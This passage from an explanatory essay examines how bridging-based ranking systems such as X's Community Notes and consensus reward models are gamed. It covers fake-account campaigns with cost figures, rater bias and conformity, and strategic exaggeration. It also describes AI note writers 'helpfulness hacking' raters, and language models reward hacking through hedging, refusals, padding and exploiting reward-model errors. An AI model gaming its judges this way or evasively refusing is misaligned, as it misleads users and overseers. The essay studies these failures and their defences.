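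They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine out of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a list with one statement of the same length for each view satisfies ordinary justified representation but makes the public look evenly split. Their standard gives the majority's view nine tenths of the words. This is useful for a summary of public opinion, but a reader who wants to understand the minority's reasons might prefer equal space.

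Boehmer and colleagues built a system called PROSE on these principles and tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On the Bowling Green data, participants' predicted satisfaction averaged 3.54 on a 1-to-6 scale, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote the whole list from the same suggestions in a single step. PROSE had the highest average on all four datasets, though on one set of drug reviews its lead over two of the four alternatives could have been due to chance.

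These scores are weaker evidence than the abortion trial because GPT-4o supplied them instead of the people concerned. Boehmer and colleagues used a different prompt for the evaluation so that PROSE would not be scored with its own predictions, and they report that the two sets of predictions correlated only weakly. The weak correlation makes the test more independent, but it also suggests that at least one set is a poor guide to what these people think.

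## How these objectives are gamed

A bridging score is meant to measure whether opponents agree, but it is calculated from ratings. Anyone who controls enough ratings, or learns what attracts them, can therefore change the score without changing what opponents think. Organised groups can do this deliberately, and bias among ordinary raters can have the same effect. Writers can tailor their text to the raters, and a language model in training can learn to give answers that a judge rates highly but that don't help the user.

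### Accounts that pretend to disagree

A group with fake accounts can win a simple vote count by outnumbering everyone else. Community Notes is harder to game this way, because accounts that always vote together end up on the same side of its viewpoint scale, where their joint support counts for little. But X places people on that scale based only on their past ratings. If one group's accounts have built up opposing rating histories, their support for the same note creates a synthetic consensus that looks like agreement across the divide.

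Selvam and colleagues used X's data from January 2025 to test how well manipulation with fake accounts could work. They simulated 100 fake accounts, each with 100 past ratings and a position between −0.4 and +0.4 on the viewpoint scale. They then estimated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to cross the 0.40 threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

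| Note's score beforehand | Fake accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that the simulated accounts can reach any position real raters occupy. The figure is 7.0% for the positions they actually reached. A below-median score also doesn't mean that a note is false, since many sound notes score poorly. Fewer than ten ratings never rescued a note that scored below −0.05, roughly where X labels a note Not Helpful, so the attack is most useful for notes that already have some support.

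Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50. This covers verified phone numbers for ten accounts, at $3 a month each, and about 50 cents of labor for ten ratings. It excludes the time spent building the accounts' rating histories. At the same 5 cents a rating, 100 past ratings for each account would add $50. Accounts must also be at least six months old. But a group can reuse its accounts, so the cost per note could fall well below $30 if the group isn't caught.

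The same method can remove a note. In the simulation, there were many Helpful notes that a handful of hostile ratings would push back below the threshold. X sets a slightly lower threshold for taking down a published note, but this makes removal only a little harder.

Other bridging systems share the weakness if they infer viewpoints from behaviour. Polis forms its clusters from votes, so a group could place accounts in several clusters and have them all support one statement. Asking people to declare their group doesn't solve the problem, because lying is easier than building a convincing voting record.

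### When a Not Helpful rating helps

An attacker who wants to raise a note's score may sometimes do better by rating it Not Helpful. In the earlier worked example, a Not Helpful rating from someone further out on the supporters' side tilted the fitted line and raised its height at zero, which is the note's score, from 0.33 to 0.57.

A Not Helpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score, so a sincere critic can accidentally help a note succeed, and a search for suspicious Helpful ratings could miss part of a campaign. Selvam and colleagues expect that rating a note Not Helpful in order to promote it will only rarely be an attacker's best choice. X also limits the damage by requiring Helpful ratings from both sides of zero, because a Not Helpful rating does not count towards that requirement. A score based on each side's approval rate, such as maximin, would avoid the flaw, since another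 Not Helpful rating could only lower the approval rate of the rater's side.

### Making synthetic consensus expensive

X has several defences that the simulation left out. It looks for accounts that rate the same notes unusually often, and can drop their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. This makes it risky for a group to spread its effort over many notes by reusing accounts, because reuse leaves a clearer pattern. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. The rule that a note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side does little against this attack, because the attack is designed to supply support from both sides.

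The researchers' own defence, which X has adopted, addresses contributors' freedom to choose which notes they rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. It now calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can still rate any note, but cannot make X ask the attacker's accounts for ratings. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the $30 note would cost about $3,000.

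That hundredfold increase was calculated from the cost model and has not been measured. It also depends on how many people X asks and how many respond. If few respond, the second score will be noisy and could hold back a good note. The obvious alternatives have drawbacks too. A higher threshold or stricter identity checks would make manipulation harder, but they would also delay honest notes or exclude honest contributors. X's published rating data helps attackers work out where their accounts stand, but if X stopped publishing it, outsiders could no longer find weaknesses like this one.

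The simulation treats each note's other ratings as fixed. In practice, a note that X shows to everyone attracts more ratings and may soon lose its status, though a false note could do a lot of harm in the meantime. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and its lead author was an intern there, so they have an interest in the defences looking adequate. The paper tests what attackers could do and does not measure how often anyone has done it.

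### Bias without a conspiracy

Raters can keep good notes off X without coordinating. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody knows the true quality of every note. For *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 20,000 notes, each with a set level of true helpfulness, and 10,750 raters. They generated 1.84 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as they are on X, then ran X's published algorithm on them and checked its decisions against the notes' true helpfulness.

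In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistic numbers of ratings, it left more than 40% unpublished in most conditions and 30–40% in the most favourable ones. When raters differed greatly in how generous they were, it left more than 80% unpublished. Missing ratings therefore seem to cause much of the problem, even when everyone is honest.

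The algorithm left more helpful notes unpublished and published more unhelpful ones when raters mostly chose notes from their own side. Both errors became less common when raters mostly chose notes from the other side. This is another argument for asking people to rate particular notes, which protects against selective rating as well as fake accounts.

Truong and colleagues also added "bad raters", who rate a note down because they think it is helpful. When bad raters made up about 12% of all raters and always did this, no helpful notes got through. The algorithm's filter for raters who often disagree with the outcome caught most bad raters while they were rare. Once there were enough of them to influence the outcome, they no longer disagreed with it, and the filter stopped working.

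A group that attacked only notes with one political slant had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of them. Notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. If the other raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by slant, a group as small as 5% of raters could block at least 90% of the targeted notes.

Five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data for June 2025 would be about 58,000 accounts. A real campaign could succeed with far fewer accounts by concentrating on a few notes, whereas the simulated raters' ratings were scattered across thousands. Partisans who sincerely dislike every correction of their own side would give similar ratings without coordinating, and no detector of coordinated behaviour should remove them for it.

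The error rates also make the algorithm look worse than it is in ordinary conditions. A simulated note counts as helpful if its true score is at least 0.40, so a note at 0.41 that the algorithm scores at 0.39 is an error. Such errors are common because X deliberately uses penalties that pull scores towards zero. Without bad raters, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the ones a perfect algorithm would have chosen. But when a quarter of raters were attacking one side's notes, that side's published notes were on average 55% less helpful.

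Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side. In their simulation, the publication rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%. But on X, a fall could also mean that one side had started writing worse notes, so someone would still have to check the notes.

### Rewarding agreement with the outcome

X has to decide which raters to trust, and it does so largely by checking whether their ratings match each note's eventual status. Since September 2022, it has also used this record to decide who may write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this encourages people to guess the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. They describe a rater's choice as a compromise:

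$$a=\rho\,r+(1-\rho)\,m$$

Here $r$ is the rating the person privately thinks the note deserves, $m$ is the outcome they expect, and $a$ is the rating they give. The weight $\rho$ is 1 for someone who ignores the reward and is, by assumption, lower on controversial notes. Someone who thinks a note deserves 0.9, expects an outcome of 0.3 and gives the two equal weight will rate it 0.6.

Conformity of this kind would undermine bridging even if the final status were usually right. Agreement between opponents is informative because each side has reached its own judgement. If people on one side are predicting what the system will decide, their agreement adds little, and the score overstates the level of support.

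Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of conformity in ratings from before and after the change. The share of contributors on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

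The share of posts whose first note became Helpful rose less on controversial topics, from 6.1% to 12.6%, than on other topics, where it rose from 6.2% to 19.9%. Contributors on the smaller side also shifted away from rating controversial notes. The share of their ratings that went to these notes was 7.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if they had followed the same trend as everyone else.

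This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of proof. The policy applied to everyone at once, X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and within weeks the company changed owners and the United States held midterm elections. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of topics does not identify a cause.

Contributors' ratings may also depend less on their viewpoint because they have started judging notes on their merits, as a bridging system is supposed to encourage. Bertani and colleagues saw a similar convergence after X dropped majority rule earlier that year, and took it as a sign of less polarisation. Ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. X could test this by telling a random sample of contributors that certain ratings would not affect their record, and checking whether those ratings were more partisan or more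 independent.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency instead. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions, and then fits the model again with weights of

$$w_u=\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the average squared error for rater $u$. Someone whose average squared error is 0.05 counts four times as much as someone at 0.20. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as their viewpoint explains the disagreement. In tests on a year of ratings, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

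This method rewards raters for being predictable instead of for guessing the outcome. A partisan who always votes the party line is easier to predict than a careful person who sometimes changes sides, so the partisan's ratings would count for more. Fake accounts that imitate a viewpoint would probably be the most predictable. The test measured only how well the method predicts ratings, so it doesn't show that the method would select more accurate notes.

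### Writing for the raters

People who write notes can learn what earns high ratings, and AI writers can learn it much faster. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model that maximises ratings might produce notes that sound neutral and cite many sources but are wrong. They add that a capable model could assemble respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for volunteers to spot.

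Anyone tracking only the number of Helpful notes would mistake this for an improvement. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 proposed notes were accurate, as were 97% of the published ones. If better writing raised the approval rate for inaccurate notes from about 1% to 5%, the accurate share of published notes would fall to 89%, but the total number of Helpful notes would rise by about a tenth.

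Li and Bakker's field test provides the best evidence about what raters reward. Raters can attach tags to explain a rating, and the table compares the tags on AI and human notes for the same posts. It shows positive tags as a share of ratings that were at least somewhat favourable, and negative tags as a share of those that were at least somewhat critical.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
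| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The AI notes did better on tone and sourcing, but critics called them incorrect about as often as human notes, and the small difference could be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if AI were better at sounding reliable than at being right, or if raters could judge tone easily but rarely had time to check facts.

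The AI's better sourcing was partly real. Li and Bakker checked the cited websites against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and the AI's sources averaged 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.21 for people's. But the ratings covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones, and they don't measure whether a note reports its source accurately.

There is less evidence that notes are becoming bland. The AI notes contained less abusive language, but they were longer (36 words against 27), harder to read and more negative in tone. Li and Bakker did not train their AI writer on ratings, so their study can't show the effects of such training. A test for blandness would have to measure whether a trained model's notes become more alike over time.

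X's own Community Writer has gone much further in optimising for raters. Miller and colleagues describe a component that compares each draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, to avoid repeating mistakes. As a safeguard for posts with images or video, a model also examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages, and rejects the draft if they don't support it. For example, if a note says a picture is old, the source must contain the same picture.

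The daily limits for AI writers also give developers an incentive to avoid the subjects where corrections face the most resistance. The limits depend on recent success, and X publishes a far larger share of notes on scams than on elections. A writer with an average record on each topic could submit more than ten times as many notes a day about scams as about elections. X could reduce this incentive by comparing each writer's success with the average for the same topic.

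### An accuracy check is missing

None of these studies of AI writers had experts check whether the notes were true. Miller and colleagues evaluated the Community Writer by its Helpful notes, the views they received and the ratings they used up. The 97% accuracy figure they cite for vaccine notes dates from before X allowed AI writers, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of notes by models that have learned from ratings.

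Auditing the notes' accuracy would not be difficult. Indicator, which covered the growth of AI note writing in 2026, counted nearly 61,000 Helpful notes since AI writers joined. If experts checked a random 400 of the AI-written ones and found 95% accurate, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Checking a matching sample of human notes would show whether the AI notes were more or less accurate. Including some notes that failed to earn Helpful status would show whether raters were still selecting for accuracy.

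Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI tools that look for counter-evidence, or having one model argue against a note while another defends it. This could help volunteers who lack time to research a claim. But in a debate, raters would have to judge which model argued better, so a persuasive model could still sway them.

A note can also mislead people before the bridging rule has any effect. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false note about footage of a "No Kings" protest in October 2025 that led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. According to an editor at NewsGuard, the note spread as a screenshot before contributors had finished rating it. A clear "not yet approved" label across every proposed note would at least make such screenshots less convincing.

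### Fence-sitting for reward

If a language model is trained with a judge that rewards answers for treating both sides alike, the model can score well by saying nothing of substance. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developer wanted. Phan and colleagues warn that training on balance alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and empty summaries of both sides.

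Suppose a judge gives 4 points to a perfectly balanced answer and 2 points to one with a slight slant. A model that avoids taking any position earns 4 every time. A model that tries to give useful answers, but slants half of them slightly, averages 3. Training would therefore favour the first model, even though its answers are useless.

Political Consistency Training avoids this by multiplying by its helpfulness score, which raises the second model's average to 9 and leaves the fence-sitter's at 4. Phan and colleagues also used different models as judges in training and testing, so the trained model could not do well in the test merely by exploiting one judge's quirks.

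The defence works only as well as the judge's criteria for helpfulness. A long answer with headings and statistics may look substantial but avoid the question. Developers could test for this by asking readers what they learned from an answer, or whether they could now explain each side's case.

### Mistakes that look like consensus

When a reward model predicts how each group would rate an answer, training also favours answers that the model overrates. Suppose people would rate 16 drafts equally, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The draft with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 0.9 points on average. With 1,000 equally good drafts, that rises to 1.6 points.

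Small groups are especially vulnerable to this problem. They usually supply the least data, so predictions of their ratings contain the largest errors. Whenever a small group scores lowest, the maximin rule concentrates training on these predictions. The model could then learn to use phrases that raise the group's predicted approval even though the group doesn't like them.

The best defence is to show the trained model's answers to real members of each group and add their ratings to the data. A cheaper check is to hold out a second reward model, trained on different people's ratings, and stop training when its scores begin to diverge from those of the first. This check would miss any mistakes that both reward models share, such as a stereotype about how religious people talk.

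Models can pad their answers to game objectives that reward a range of views. If a model earns a point for every view it mentions, it can split "vouchers for poor families" into five views with different income limits. It can also include a weak version of an argument that nobody who holds the view would recognise. Fixing the list of views before scoring prevents the splitting, and asking people whether the answer represents them prevents the weak versions. A word limit, like the one Boehmer and colleagues use for sets of statements, discourages padding because each extra view leaves less room for the others.

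### Groups that exaggerate

People who supply ratings may also have a reason to misreport them. In the example from the start, group A likes answer P best, group B likes R best, and Q is the compromise. Suppose the groups are now the same size and rate each answer from 0 to 10. A's true ratings of P, Q and R are 8, 7 and 2, and B's are 3, 7 and 8. Either group can exaggerate by giving its favourite 10 and the other two 0.

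| Ratings | Average for P, Q and R | Minimum for P, Q and R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups honest | 5.5, 7, 5 | 3, 7, 2 | Q wins under both rules |
| A exaggerates | 6.5, 3.5, 4 | 3, 0, 0 | P wins under both rules |
| Both exaggerate | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | P and R tie on average, all three tie on the minimum |

By exaggerating, group A gets an answer it values at 8 instead of 7, while the value of the outcome to group B falls from 7 to 3. If B exaggerates too, the compromise that both groups like either loses or ties with two other answers.

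Under the average, A gains by overrating P and by underrating Q and R. Under maximin, overrating P has no effect, because B's low rating already determines P's score. A only has to underrate Q and R, and a rating of 2 for each would be enough.

Group size also matters much more under the average than under maximin. If A makes up a tenth of the public, even its most extreme ratings leave P with an average of 3.7 and R with 7.2, so R wins. Under maximin, P still wins. Maximin, the rule that protects small groups best, therefore also gives them the most to gain by exaggerating.

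Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 10 would not help, because the harmful lie is about the answer in the middle. Raters can also lie in comparisons, by choosing one answer more consistently than they honestly would. In the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, so a rater who would honestly choose an answer 62% of the time can raise the estimated reward gap from about 0.5 to 4.6 by choosing it 99% of the time.

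In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three outcomes can win, any rule that picks one from people's rankings must either be open to strategic voting or let one person always decide the outcome. A rule can still be strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by lying, if people's preferences have a simple enough structure.

The median is the standard example of a rule that resists misreporting. Suppose five people want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 400 words, and each prefers a length closer to their own ideal. The average is 220. If the last person claims to want 1,000 words, the average rises to 340, much nearer to the 400 they really want. The median is 200 in both cases, so they gain nothing by lying.

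But using the median defeats much of the purpose of bridging. If 60% of people want one thing and 40% want another, the median is what the majority wants. It also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and it requires preferences that can be placed along a single line, which is possible for length but not for most political questions. Developers who want to protect minorities have to accept some risk that people will exaggerate their preferences.

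Developers can reduce the risk of dishonest ratings by choosing who supplies them. Paid labellers with no stake in the result have little reason to lie, though they may not represent anyone. Campaigners who volunteer to speak for a group have far more reason to lie. A random sample of each group's members is a reasonable compromise, particularly if they rate answers to many different questions and don't know which ratings will affect the model. Individual members could still exaggerate, but campaigners could not fill the panel with people who had agreed to do so.
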